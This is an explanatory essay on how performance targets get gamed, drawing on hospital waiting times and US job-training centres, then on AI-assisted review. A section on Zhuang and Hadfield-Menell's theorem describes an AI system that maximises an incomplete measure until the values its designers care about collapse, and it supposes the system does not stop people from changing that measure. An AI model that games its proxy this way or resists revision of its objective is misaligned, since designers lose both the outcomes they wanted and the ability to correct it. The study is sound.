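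Similarly, the best pay-per-call bonus in the earlier worked example was worth paying even though most of the effort it produced was gaming.

Comparing results before and after a target was introduced can mislead, because other things change over time. Bevan and Hood give a better comparison for a different target, on waits for planned hospital admission. In March 2003, almost nobody on the list in England had waited more than 12 months, according to the official figures. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which didn't publish ratings that shamed hospitals for missing targets, the shares were 10%, 16% and 22%. Auditors who visited 41 English trusts found evidence of deliberate misreporting at three, but cheating would have to have been much more common to account for the whole gap.

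A target can also fail the same test. One large English hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Every new appointment may have been real and the records accurate, but it is hard to imagine shorter waits making up for the lost vision.

Gaming still matters because it makes the measure useless for judging the scheme. An evaluator needs evidence from a source that people working under the target had no reason or chance to distort. Gruber and colleagues took their data on deaths from national records, which hospital managers couldn't change by moving a patient to a ward.

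### Where a target is likely to do more good than harm

A handful of cases can't establish general rules, but in the ones that went well, the measure was close to the goal. A fitted windscreen is most of what Safelite's customers want, and for someone with sepsis, a shorter wait for treatment is a large part of good care. By contrast, the eye clinic's measure covered only new patients, although the same doctors also had to treat existing ones.

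It also helps if results are hard to fake. An installer can't count one windscreen as two, the way a call-centre operator can split one call into two. The ambulance service's target was much easier to game. It required crews to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but the rules left room for argument about when the clock started and which calls counted as life-threatening. Some trusts put fewer than 10% of their calls in that category and others more than 50%. Inspectors found that a third of trusts had "corrected" their response times to bring them under eight minutes.

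Someone outside the scheme should check the quality of the work. At Safelite, customers did this unprompted when they came back with a broken windscreen. Hospital patients often can't tell whether their care was good, so Bevan and Hood recommend proper audits of the data and random inspection visits.

A target can also help more where people were neglecting the goal. Gruber and colleagues conclude that, without a target, emergency departments were not making the best decisions about waiting times, perhaps because doctors didn't know how much a delay mattered for some patients. If the departments had already been making the best decisions, pressure to go faster could only have made things worse.

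Finally, the target has to remain achievable. The estimate of lives saved comes from years when most hospitals were meeting the standard or nearly meeting it. By December 2019, they dealt with only 79.8% of patients within four hours. Once a patient has waited longer than that, the target gives staff no reason to hurry, and a hospital with many such patients can improve its figure most easily by concentrating on people with minor problems. In a 2024 newspaper article, *The four-hour A&E target is a sham*, the emergency doctor Galloway accuses hospitals of gaming that March's figures while leaving the sickest patients at risk. This is one doctor's account, but it fits the incentive, and the favourable results from 2011–13 don't rule it out.

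The IFS accepts that a target limited to the sickest patients might do better, but warns that when patients arrive, doctors often don't know which of them have a condition that can't wait. Hospitals could also change the diagnoses they record to suit the target. A four-hour limit for everyone speeds up care for many patients who don't need to be seen so quickly, but also for those with an urgent condition that nobody has recognised yet, such as a stroke.

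## Does a fixed scheme get worse with time, and does revising it help?

The four-hour target probably became less useful once waits had grown far beyond the limit. An unrevised scheme can also get worse when conditions stay the same, because people learn how it works.

### How a measure wears out

General Electric introduced "360-degree" reviews, in which colleagues rate one another. According to *Learning to Game the System* (Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos, 2020), the ratings helped to separate good managers from bad ones for the first few years, but then employees learned to rate each other so that everyone did well. In the late 2000s, FBI headquarters began holding sessions to assess the bureau's progress, and field office staff also learned to give answers that headquarters would accept, whatever the facts were.

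Scores can also bunch without any gaming, as Strathern noted of degree results. If two years of coaching bring every call-centre operator to between 56 and 60 calls a day, callers may be getting much better service. But a difference of two calls a day is mostly luck, so the manager can no longer use the count to decide whom to promote.

In 1994, the management scholars Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta described a "performance paradox", which ANZSOG, a school of government in Australia and New Zealand, defines as a weak correlation between performance indicators and performance itself. In a later book chapter, *The running down of performance measures* (Meyer, 2010), Meyer argues that a measure becomes less useful for distinguishing good performance from bad as people respond to it. If scores converge because everyone has improved, the organisation just needs a finer measure. Car makers, for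 example, moved from counting defects to weighting them by severity.

### Ninety days to find a job

The best-documented case of officials trying to keep up with gaming comes from American job training. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, more than 620 local centres trained people on low incomes. The Department of Labor wanted each centre to raise its trainees' earnings as much as possible for the money. Measuring that would have required knowing what the trainees would have earned without training. An experiment that worked this out for only 16 centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million (Courty and Marschke, 2003, *Making Government Accountable*).

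So the department chose a measure it could calculate by the end of the year: the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their case. Centres that beat a set standard received a modest budget increase.

Officials already knew that centres could game the scheme by keeping cases open. Under the previous programme, centres could close a case whenever they liked, and some waited two or three years after last seeing the trainee. The department therefore told centres to close the case of anyone who had received no services for 90 days.

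Training centres could still game the timing of their reports within the 90-day limit. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) examines when centres closed their cases. If a trainee had a job on the last day of training, the centre tended to close the case at once, because about a quarter of such trainees would no longer be in the same job three months later. If the trainee had no job, the centre waited and closed the case on the first day of work, or on day 90 if no job turned up. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) reports that this timing raised the recorded employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%.

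Because of the waiting, centres also had a stock of unemployed trainees at the end of each year and could choose which year's figures to count them in. Suppose the standard is 60%, and a centre has closed 100 cases so far and has 20 unemployed trainees whose 90 days have not run out.

| Trainees with jobs among the 100 | Rate if the centre closes all 20 cases now | Best choice for the centre |
|---|---|---|
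| 75 | 62.5% | Close all 20, since it still meets the standard |
| 63 | 52.5% | Close 5, which brings it to exactly 60%, and hold back 15 |
| 50 | 41.7% | Close all 20, since this year is lost anyway |

Courty and Marschke found that centres doing very well or very badly ended the enrolment of their unemployed trainees sooner than centres near the standard. The centres with no chance of an award were taking a "big bath", like Jensen's executives.

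The timing seems to have used up staff time that could have gone into training, a loss the department could not have corrected by subtracting 11 points from every centre's results. Training raised earnings the least in the centres that used this timing the most. Centres were also more likely to cut training short in June, when the programme year ended, and people who trained in June gained less from it.

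The earnings estimates came from an experiment that randomly assigned applicants to training or a control group, so the centres couldn't improve them by choosing when to close a case. The comparison between centres is weaker evidence, because a badly run centre might both manipulate when it closes cases and train people poorly. Bad management doesn't explain the June result as easily, though people who train in early summer may differ from those who train in autumn.

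### Moving the date

In 1990 the department began measuring trainees' employment and earnings over the three months after a centre closed their case. Congress's auditors had reported that the old measure led centres to concentrate on quick job placement, which had no long-term effect on skills.

Centres responded to the new date as well. When Courty and Marschke surveyed them in 1994, nine of the eleven administrators who answered the relevant questions said staff now kept track of trainees until the three months were up. One centre phoned at weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Others offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances, or pressed employers to keep the trainee on. Some of this help may have led to lasting jobs. But all the administrators said contact stopped after the third month, which suggests that the measurement date mattered more to them than trainees' needs.

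The department also stopped rewarding centres for a low cost per job, in the belief that this discouraged longer training. Heckman and colleagues describe a study by Marschke that found mixed results. The later measurement date seemed to encourage the kinds of training that raise long-term earnings. Dropping the cost measure undid that gain, because centres then offered more vocational classes, which were the most expensive of the main kinds of training and raised earnings the least. The cost measure had been useful for a reason that officials apparently hadn't noticed. (Companies that sold classroom training had lobbied against it, so learning from experience may not have been the only reason it went.)

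The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 replaced the programme in 2000. It moved the date again, to six months after training, and added surveys of trainees and employers. It also compared trainees' earnings before and after training, but people often sign up just after their earnings have dropped, so their earnings would probably have risen again without the training.

Courty and Marschke don't think the department could have found a better measure at the start by checking which one correlated best with gains in earnings. People who work under a measure every day learn its weak points in a way that officials can't, and a correlation from before the reward was introduced doesn't show how people will respond to the reward. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke propose checking whether the correlation falls once the organisation starts paying for performance on the measure. They found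 some evidence of such a fall when the three-month measures came in. But honest improvement can also weaken the correlation if it leaves everyone with nearly the same score.

They advise trying a measure, watching what people do, and then changing it. They regard most of the department's changes as improvements. The case is a fair argument for revision, though it also shows how slow revision can be. The 90-day rule determined centres' scores for most of the 1980s, and the three-month measures lasted for another decade.

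### The price of raising the bar

Revising a scheme can also take away people's reason to do well under it, which economists call the *ratchet effect*. A factory might pay a worker £10 for every unit above a target and make this year's output next year's target. An extra unit then earns the worker £10 this year but raises next year's target by one, which costs the worker £10 next year. At an interest rate of 5%, that later loss is equivalent to losing £9.52 today, so the real reward for the extra unit is 48p.

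The same scheme rewards erratic output. Suppose two workers both start with a target of 100 units. One makes 105, 110, 115 and 120 units over four years and earns a bonus of £50 each year, or £200 in all. The other makes 80, 120, 80 and 120. This worker gets nothing in the bad years and £400 in each good one, or £800 in all, despite making 50 fewer units than the first worker over the four years.

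The Department of Labor's first approach avoided the worst of this by setting the basic standard at the 25th percentile of earlier results across the country, so a single centre could hardly affect its own future standard. But the centres could still raise it together. The standard for adult employment rose from 47.0% in 1984 to 57.1% in 1985, 62.4% in 1986 and 68.0% in 1988. We can't tell from these figures how much of the rise came from better training, because the early ones drew on results from before the awards began, and later ones included whatever centres had gained by timing. When gaming inflates the scores used to set the standard, a centre that reports honestly has to achieve more to meet it.

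The Workforce Investment Act went further and required "continuous performance improvement", with targets that rose each year. States negotiated their own targets, which gave them a reason to ask for low ones at first, and the department told North Carolina that its targets were too low. Over the first three years the average target rose from about 66% to 71%. Unemployment rose too, from 3.9% to 5.4%, so trainees found it harder to get work just as states needed more of them to find it. After two years, 38 states were at risk of penalties for repeatedly missing their goals. Heckman and colleagues report that some local offices responded by limiting services for people who seemed unlikely to get and keep a job.

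The usual remedy is for the principal to promise not to raise a target because people have met it, or to follow strict rules for changing it. The principal can do this and still follow the advice to keep revising, by changing *what* it counts and leaving the level alone. If a call-centre manager stops paying for calls under a minute, the change mainly takes money from operators who hang up on people, whereas raising the daily quota from 60 to 70 because the staff reached 60 takes it from those who worked hardest. But staff have to trust the manager to change only what is counted.

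### Changing a measure before anyone games it

The department changed its rules after centres had learned to game them. Li and colleagues study when it is better to change the rules before that happens. In their model, a job has two tasks, and the firm's measure detects neglect of one better than neglect of the other. At first, neither the firm nor the worker knows which task this is. The worker can find out by neglecting one task and seeing whether anyone notices.

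At the call centre, the manager might check recorded calls against a list that catches wrong diagnoses but not missing notes. An operator skips the notes for a week and hears nothing. If skipping them saves £10 worth of effort a week, this discovery is worth £500 over the next 50 weeks. Beforehand, the operator thought there was an even chance of being caught and losing £100, so the trial was a good bet, with an expected gain of £250 against an expected loss of £50.

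If there is instead a one-in-five chance that the manager replaces the list at the end of each week, the discovery stays useful for only four more weeks on average, so it is worth £40. The expected gain from the trial drops to £20, which is less than the trial costs.

In the best contract of this kind, the worker never neglects either task because the firm might replace the measures, so the firm spends money replacing measures that nobody is gaming. This result applies when the firm and the worker care a moderate amount about their future together. If they care enough, the firm can promise bonuses strong enough that it can keep a single measure forever. No promise is credible if they care too little, and they are better off parting.

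Random replacement defends against workers who experiment to find a measure's weak points. Workers may also learn those weak points over time while doing their jobs honestly. If they learn mainly this way, Li and colleagues find that a fixed replacement schedule can be better, with the firm keeping each measure until someone has probably worked out its weak points. They think the job-training example fits this pattern, because centres could learn the timing trick by studying how the department calculated the rate.

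The model assumes that the firm has plenty of replacement measures and that knowing one measure's weak point reveals nothing about the next one's. The second assumption did not hold for the department, because each of its new measures still had a date that centres knew in advance.

### Keeping part of the rule uncertain

Courty and Marschke suggest checking whether trainees have jobs on a random day within a long window, without telling centres the date in advance. Centres would then have a reason to help people stay employed throughout the window. Jeremy Bentham made a similar argument in 1830, that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they didn't know what the examiners would ask.

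Publishing all the details of a scheme can make it easier to game. The magazine U.S. News published the weights it used to rank American law schools, and schools found ways to raise their scores, such as admitting fewer full-time students to lift the median test result and creating jobs for their own graduates.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, work out when uncertainty is worth having. Their model has two tasks, and only the worker knows which one they find easier. If the firm announces a fixed rate of pay for each task, it can't get both kinds of worker to do some of both, even by offering a choice of contracts. The alternative is to announce two possible sets of rates and choose between them at random after the work is done. (A case-dependent bonus is different, because people know the rule for each case in advance.)

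Suppose an operator has eight hours to divide between calls and notes. At the end of the shift, a coin toss decides which task pays £20 an hour, and the other pays nothing. Eight hours of calls earn either £160 or nothing, while four hours of each task earn £80 for certain. Both average £80, so an operator who dislikes risk has a good reason to split the time, even if writing notes is a bit more tedious.

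But workers have to bear the risk. An operator who leans towards calls and spends five hours on them gets £100 or £60, depending on the coin. In the model, the firm has to pay higher wages to make up for this, which sometimes costs more than the gaming did. Uncertainty is more likely to be worth it when workers only slightly prefer one task, strongly dislike risk, and the firm badly needs both tasks done. If workers hardly mind risk, they keep doing the easier task and the coin has no effect.

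Changing the scheme to meet this objection is hard, because people split their time to avoid risk. The firm could toss the coin every day so that most of the luck averaged out over a year, but then operators could safely go back to spending whole shifts on calls. Someone with a mortgage and no other job offers may also have to accept the risk without the higher wage.

A random date for checking on trainees looks fairer. Helping people stay in work then raises a centre's expected score, whether or not its managers dislike risk. If each trainee has a different date, luck mostly averages out across hundreds of people.

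### A theorem about fixed measures

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this question formally. In the model, a designer cares about several features of the world, but an AI system maximises a measure that covers only some of them. The designer always prefers more of each feature, but resources are limited, so past some point one can rise only if another falls.

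Whenever a feature outside the measure is above its minimum, the machine can give up a little of it to gain more of something inside the measure. So if the machine settles anywhere, every feature outside the measure has hit its minimum. That minimum might be tolerable. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a machine that keeps maximising the same incomplete measure will eventually push value for the designer below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one feature outside the measure can fall low enough.

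Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four values can't add up to more than 100. The system maximises only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows one possible path, with starting values chosen for illustration.

| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Measured total | True total |
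|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The measured total rises with each row, but the true total peaks in the second. The first step helps because revenue and engagement are scarce at the start, so the designers gain more from increasing them than they lose elsewhere. Updating the measure works for the same reason. The designers measure the features they currently value most at the margin, let the machine run briefly, check the result and choose again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each short run then leaves the designers better off, until there is no longer a clear set of features that matter most.

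The proof assumes that the machine gives up a feature only to gain something the measure covers, that it changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and that it doesn't stop them from changing the measure. If the machine might destroy things for almost no gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. The designers also need to see the state of the whole world and know what they value most in it. The Department of Labor could not do that easily, which is a large part of why its revisions took so long.

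Later work qualifies the conclusion about fixed measures. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated agents on imperfect rewards and found that training too far on those rewards often, but not always, made true performance worse. They propose stopping training early, which in the table would mean stopping near the second row. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out a range of outcomes, including one where the measure stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its designers specify what they want in astronomical detail. It also proves that even a rough measure can leave the designers better off if they limit the agent's abilities enough.

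The case for updating is stronger in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model than in a workplace, because their machine optimizes its current measure regardless of how its results will affect the next one. It would never make only 80 units this year to get an easier target next year.

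## Why would someone paid for accuracy accept wrong AI advice?

Suppose the call centre also sorts customers' emails by type of fault. An AI reads each email, suggests a category and gives its confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its answer. An operator makes the final decision and earns 6p for each email sorted correctly. This measure is very close to the goal, and there is no obvious way to game it. Yet an operator who fully understands the scheme will still accept some suggestions they could have improved on.

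Someone paid for accuracy may accept wrong AI advice because they don't know it is wrong, and checking can take more effort than the extra pay is worth to them. Researchers call it *overreliance* when people accept AI advice although their own judgement would have done better, and *underreliance* when they reject advice that would have done better.

### When thinking costs a penny

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model this as a choice between accepting the AI's answer and ignoring it to solve the case alone. Let P_AI be the AI's chance of being right and P_H the operator's chance when working alone. A correct answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and solving the case takes effort that the operator values at λ. Accepting is then worth

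P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β

and solving is worth

P_H·γ − (1 − P_H)·β − λ.

The operator accepts when the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

If judging an email took no effort, the operator would accept the AI's advice exactly when the AI was at least as accurate as they were. The last term, which accounts for effort, lowers that bar. Suppose a correct answer earns γ = 6p, mistakes carry no penalty, the effort of judging an email is valued at λ = 1p, and the operator is right 80% of the time. The bar is then 0.80 − 1/6, or about 63%, so the operator accepts advice that is right only 64% of the time. Over 100 such emails, accepting leads to 36 mistakes instead of 20, but the operator is 4p better off after counting the effort saved.

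Higher stakes raise the bar, and a penalty does this as well as a reward:

| Reward | Penalty | Lowest AI accuracy the operator accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 2p | 0 | 30% |
| 6p | 0 | 63% |
| 6p | 6p | 72% |
| 60p | 0 | 78% |

An operator on a flat salary, with nothing riding on any single email, would accept everything.

The proof is about an imaginary operator who knows their own accuracy and trusts the AI's confidence, which is *calibrated*, meaning that answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Real people also overrely for other reasons, such as when an AI claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time. The proof is useful because it excludes those reasons. If even someone with nothing left to learn overrelies on the AI, better explanations and training can't remove all overreliance.

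The operator in the example may not be doing anything wrong. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) contains the original version of the rule, which treats effort as a loss to the team. If a correctly sorted email is worth only 6p to the call centre, the 16 extra correct emails are worth 96p but take £1 of effort, so accepting the AI's advice is better for everyone. If a correctly sorted email is worth £1, the call centre loses £16 to save the operator £1 of effort. The incentive is misaligned only in the second case, where the reward is far below what a correct answer is worth. Holstein and colleagues themselves accept that people doing low-stakes work may reasonably give up a little accuracy to save effort.

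Bansal and colleagues studied how to train an AI whose advice people ignore when its confidence is below the bar. Making the ignored advice more accurate doesn't help the team of person and AI. On one artificial dataset, they retrained a simple classifier to be reliable where people would accept its advice. The team's average score rose from 0.593 to 0.654, even though the classifier's own accuracy fell from about 86% to 69%. But the people in these tests were simulated and followed the rule exactly, and the same kind of retraining lowered the team's score on four real datasets.

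### A bonus for solving it alone

Holstein and colleagues suggest adding a bonus, θ, for people who solve a case alone and get it right. The rule becomes

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ·P_H − λ)/(γ + β).

When θ = λ/P_H, the last term is zero and the bias disappears. In the example, the bonus is 1p/0.80 = 1.25p. Solving alone is then worth 0.80 × 7.25p − 1p = 4.8p to the operator, the same as accepting advice that is right 80% of the time.

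The right bonus depends on the case. An email that the operator has only a 40% chance of sorting correctly needs a bonus of 2.5p. If the call centre pays 2.5p on every email, then on easier ones, which the operator sorts correctly 80% of the time, they will accept advice only if it is at least 97% likely to be right. They will therefore reject advice that is right 96% of the time. A uniform bonus can thus correct overreliance on hard emails but cause underreliance on easy ones. To set the bonus case by case, the call centre would have to know λ and P_H for each email, which Holstein and colleagues acknowledge are hard to observe.

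The model also leaves out an easier way to earn the bonus, which is to choose "solve" and then enter the AI's answer. Some of the 180 people in Holstein and colleagues' own experiment did this.

### Why a better AI makes checking more expensive

In many jobs, people check the AI's work for mistakes instead of redoing it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that paying for this checking gets harder as the AI improves, which they call the "human-AI contracting paradox". In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon explains that workers put less effort into a careful review because they can see it is unlikely to find anything.

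Yin, Su and Li set out the mathematics in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). From here on, p is the AI's error rate, not pence. A reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, at a cost c(e), and catches and corrects an AI error with probability q(e). The final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses it, so accuracy is 1 − p + p·q(e).

Take the simple case where q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, in pounds, and the firm pays R for each correct answer. The reviewer maximises

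R(1 − p + p·e) − e²/2.

One more unit of effort adds R·p to expected pay and costs e, so the reviewer stops adding effort at e = R·p. To get an effort of 0.5, the firm must pay R = 0.5/p.

| AI error rate | Reward per correct answer | Average pay per answer | Errors caught per 1,000 answers | Pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | £2.50 | £2.25 | 100 | £22.50 |
| 5% | £10 | £9.75 | 25 | £390 |
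| 1% | £50 | £49.75 | 5 | £9,950 |

The reviewer works equally hard in every row, and the effort costs them 12.5 pence per answer. Nearly all of the money in the bottom row rewards the AI's work, since a reviewer who approved everything unread would still collect £49.50 per answer on average. The firm has to offer such a large reward because effort affects only one answer in a hundred.

This can make a worse AI more attractive. Suppose each wrong answer costs the firm £1,000. If the AI errs 20% of the time, a reward of £5 per correct answer is enough to get full effort from the reviewer, who then catches every mistake, so the firm spends £5 per answer. If the AI errs 1% of the time, full effort would cost £100 per answer. The firm does better to drop the review and accept an average loss of £10 per answer, which is still twice what it spent with the worse AI. According to the Wharton AI &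 Analytics Initiative, Bastani and Cachon think a rational firm might hold back on advanced AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

Firms may also stop paying for careful work because AI has made careless work easier. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models a worker whose careful work always succeeds and whose careless work succeeds with some probability, say 60%. The firm sees only the result and can't pay less than zero. Suppose careful work costs the worker £4 of effort and careless work £2. To get careful work, the firm must pay at least £5 for a success, because careful work raises the chance of being paid by 40 percentage points and 40% of £5 just covers the extra £2.

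Now an AI tool cuts the cost of careful work to £3.50 and of careless work to 50 pence. The gap between them has grown to £3, so the firm has to pay £7.50 for careful work. If a success is worth £15, the firm's profit from careful work falls from £10 to £7.50. The firm instead pays a flat 50 pence and accepts careless work, which earns it £8.50. It has lost £1.50, and the worker, who used to come out £1 ahead, now breaks even. Fahn and colleagues prove that AI can leave both sides worse off in this way, but they don't test whether it has.

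### How general is the problem?

A more complex scheme than the reward in the table might cost less, but Yin and colleagues prove two limits on how low the pay can go. If pay rises in a straight line with the number of correct answers and the reviewer doesn't mind risk, the average pay needed to keep effort above any fixed level is at least C/p, where p is the error rate and C is a constant that depends on that level. Under any other scheme based only on accuracy, the pay needed still grows without limit as p falls, though the guaranteed growth is much slower. For a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, that pay is at least C·log(1/p). Going from a 20% error rate to 1% multiplies 1/p by 20 but log(1/p) by less than three.

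Most ordinary quality control is based only on accuracy. This includes random spot checks, test questions with known answers, bonuses for a high overall score and checks on whether reviewers agree with one another. Under any of these, a reviewer who trusts a very good AI will nearly always pass.

The second result applies only to a payment scheme that the firm never revises, because its proof requires the same rule to keep people working at every possible error rate. A firm that knows the current error rate can pay less. Suppose the AI errs 1% of the time, and the firm pays £82 for a batch of 100 answers if they are all correct and nothing if any is wrong. The reviewer's best effort is again about 0.5, but the average pay is about 50 pence per answer instead of £49.75.

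Batching saves a lot of money, but it has drawbacks. The firm must find out whether all 100 answers are right, and a reviewer who works as hard as intended still goes unpaid for about four batches in ten. The batch also has to grow as the AI improves. At an error rate of 0.01%, a batch of 100 would again cost about £50 per answer, and the firm would need batches of 10,000 to bring the cost down.

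Both results also assume that pay can't be negative. If the firm could fine reviewers £50 for every error they missed, effort would again be 0.5 at an error rate of 1%. The fines would average 25 pence per answer, so a fee of 37.5 pence per answer would cover them and compensate reviewers for their effort. But the fine for a single missed error would equal the fees for 133 answers, and few people could accept such terms. The threat of dismissal works a bit like a fine, though the Wells Fargo bankers' experience suggests it can also give people a reason to cheat.

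### Planting errors on purpose

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in the AI's advice instead of relying on its natural mistakes. The firm takes a small share of tasks, ρ, for which it already knows the right answers, and makes sure that the AI gets them wrong. It pays a bonus b to a reviewer who gives the right answer to one of these tasks. The reviewer knows how often the firm plants errors but not where they are.

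Each unit of effort now adds ρ·b to expected pay, so in the simple case the reviewer chooses e = ρ·b, which does not depend on the AI's error rate. If the firm plants errors in 5% of tasks and pays £10 for each one corrected, effort is 0.5 whether the AI errs 20% of the time or 0.01%, and bonuses average 25 pence per task. In the earlier example, where a wrong answer costs £1,000, full effort would cost the firm £1 per task plus the cost of planting errors, and the firm would no longer have a reason to prefer the worse AI.

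The firm can plant fewer errors and pay more for each one caught. A 1% error rate with a £50 bonus gives the same ρ·b and takes up less of the reviewers' time with questions the firm can already answer. But pay then depends more on luck, and people who dislike risk respond less to a rare large bonus than to a frequent small one.

The scheme fails if reviewers can recognise the planted items. Someone who can spot them at a glance will work on those and approve the rest unread. Partial recognition also weakens the scheme, because reviewers' effort on an ordinary-looking task depends on how likely they think it is to be planted. If 5% of tasks are planted but reviewers have learned to put the chance at 4% for ordinary-looking ones, their effort on those drops from 0.5 to 0.4.

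Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make planted errors convincing. A firm can reuse real mistakes that the AI made and someone corrected. These look natural, but they are limited in number and presumably become scarcer as the AI improves. The firm can also alter the AI's correct answers, which is easy to do in bulk but may leave recognisable traces. With numerical answers, the size of the alteration is hard to get right, because a careful reviewer may accept a small one and even a careless reviewer will notice a large one. In work like proofreading, where mistakes are hard to find and easy to fix, it matters less if reviewers can recognise planted errors, as long as they still have to read the text to find them.

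The planted errors are also a new measure, so the multitask problem can return. Reviewers may learn to look for the kinds of mistake the firm plants and neglect the others. With yes-or-no questions, a reviewer can also win every bonus without reading anything by reversing all the AI's answers, since every planted answer is wrong. At the rates above, that earns 50 pence per task, while an honest reviewer is left with 12.5 pence after accounting for effort. Yin and colleagues' model doesn't include this strategy, because its reviewers only ever change answers that are wrong. A firm could prevent it by also including answers it knows to be right and withholding bonuses from anyone who changes them.

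Yin and colleagues have tested the scheme only with simulated reviewers, who chose their effort by the formula. In simulations on survey and protein data, it cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% and 70%, respectively. It still did better than the alternatives when the simulated reviewers put in only a quarter to three-quarters of the expected effort. The tests don't show what happens when people look for ways to beat the scheme.

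### What people do when the AI is confident

People pay less attention when an AI seems reliable. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built a model in which better AI weakens the incentive to pay attention, and ran an experiment with recruiters. Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that the recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse AI stayed more alert and critical.

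The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). Online participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false, earning 35 cents for each correct judgement plus a chance at $20 that rose with their accuracy. They could search the web and were shown a calibrated estimate from the AI model GPT-4o of the probability that each statement was true. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was 100% than when it was 50%.

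Some of that gap could arise because the statements the AI is sure about are also easier for people. A second stage helps separate the two explanations because the same people judged some statements with the AI's estimate and others without it. Seeing the estimate cut the average time per statement from about 48 seconds to 45. It also cut the share of statements for which people reported using outside sources from 69% to 63%. The time fell by seven seconds on statements the AI rated more than 75% likely to be true, but by only one second on those it rated between 25% and 75%.

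Participants spent less time as the AI became more accurate, which fits the incentive models, but the drop was smaller than the simplest model predicts. If effort equaled R·p, it would fall by 98% as the AI's error rate dropped from 50% to 1%. Time is only a rough measure of effort, since even a careless person has to read the statement, but these participants clearly kept working. They were all on the same pay scheme, so the experiment can't show whether they eased off because checking paid less or because the AI had already convinced them.

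A bigger problem for the acceptance rule is that participants' main mistake was relying on the AI too little. When the AI rated a statement's likelihood of being true below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mostly to overconfidence. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would add only 0.1.

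Professionals can also rely too little on AI. Wharton describes a study in which Moehring and others gave radiologists an AI that was better than about three-quarters of them. On average, the radiologists did no better with it, because they gave its predictions too little weight and overlooked that those predictions were often based on the same information they had.

To account for overconfidence, the acceptance rule can use the accuracy people think they have. Suppose an operator is right 65% of the time but believes it is 90%. With a reward of 6p and effort worth 1p, the operator accepts only advice that is right at least 0.90 − 1/6, or 73%, of the time. They therefore reject advice that is right 70% of the time, even though the wish to avoid effort still pushes them to accept. A bonus for independent work meant to offset that push, 1p/0.65 or about 1.5p, raises the threshold to 96%, so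 the operator rejects even advice that is right 95% of the time. Such a bonus is a bad idea for overconfident people, so the employer needs to know whether overconfidence or the wish to avoid effort is stronger before choosing a bonus.

### Letting the AI decide the easy cases

If people add little when the AI is confident, the firm can stop asking them about those cases. Agarwal and colleagues used the first stage to choose which cases to automate, then compared several arrangements in the second stage. For cases the AI decided, they used its expected accuracy.

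| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

The last two rows are statistically indistinguishable. Nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI, and almost none from showing people the AI's estimate on the cases they kept. When the AI's estimate was 50-50, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgement was useful in those cases.

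Dividing the cases also eases the contracting paradox, provided that the AI's mistakes are predictable. Suppose an AI makes ten errors in 1,000 answers. If the errors could be anywhere, the firm has to pay for all 1,000 reviews at the rate needed when 1% of answers are wrong. Getting an effort of 0.5 then costs £49,750 and catches about five errors. If all ten errors are among 50 answers that the AI marks as uncertain, the error rate in that group is 20%, and the firm can catch about five errors by paying £112.50 for those 50 reviews. This is why the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative advises firms to look for AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, even if it is no more accurate overall.

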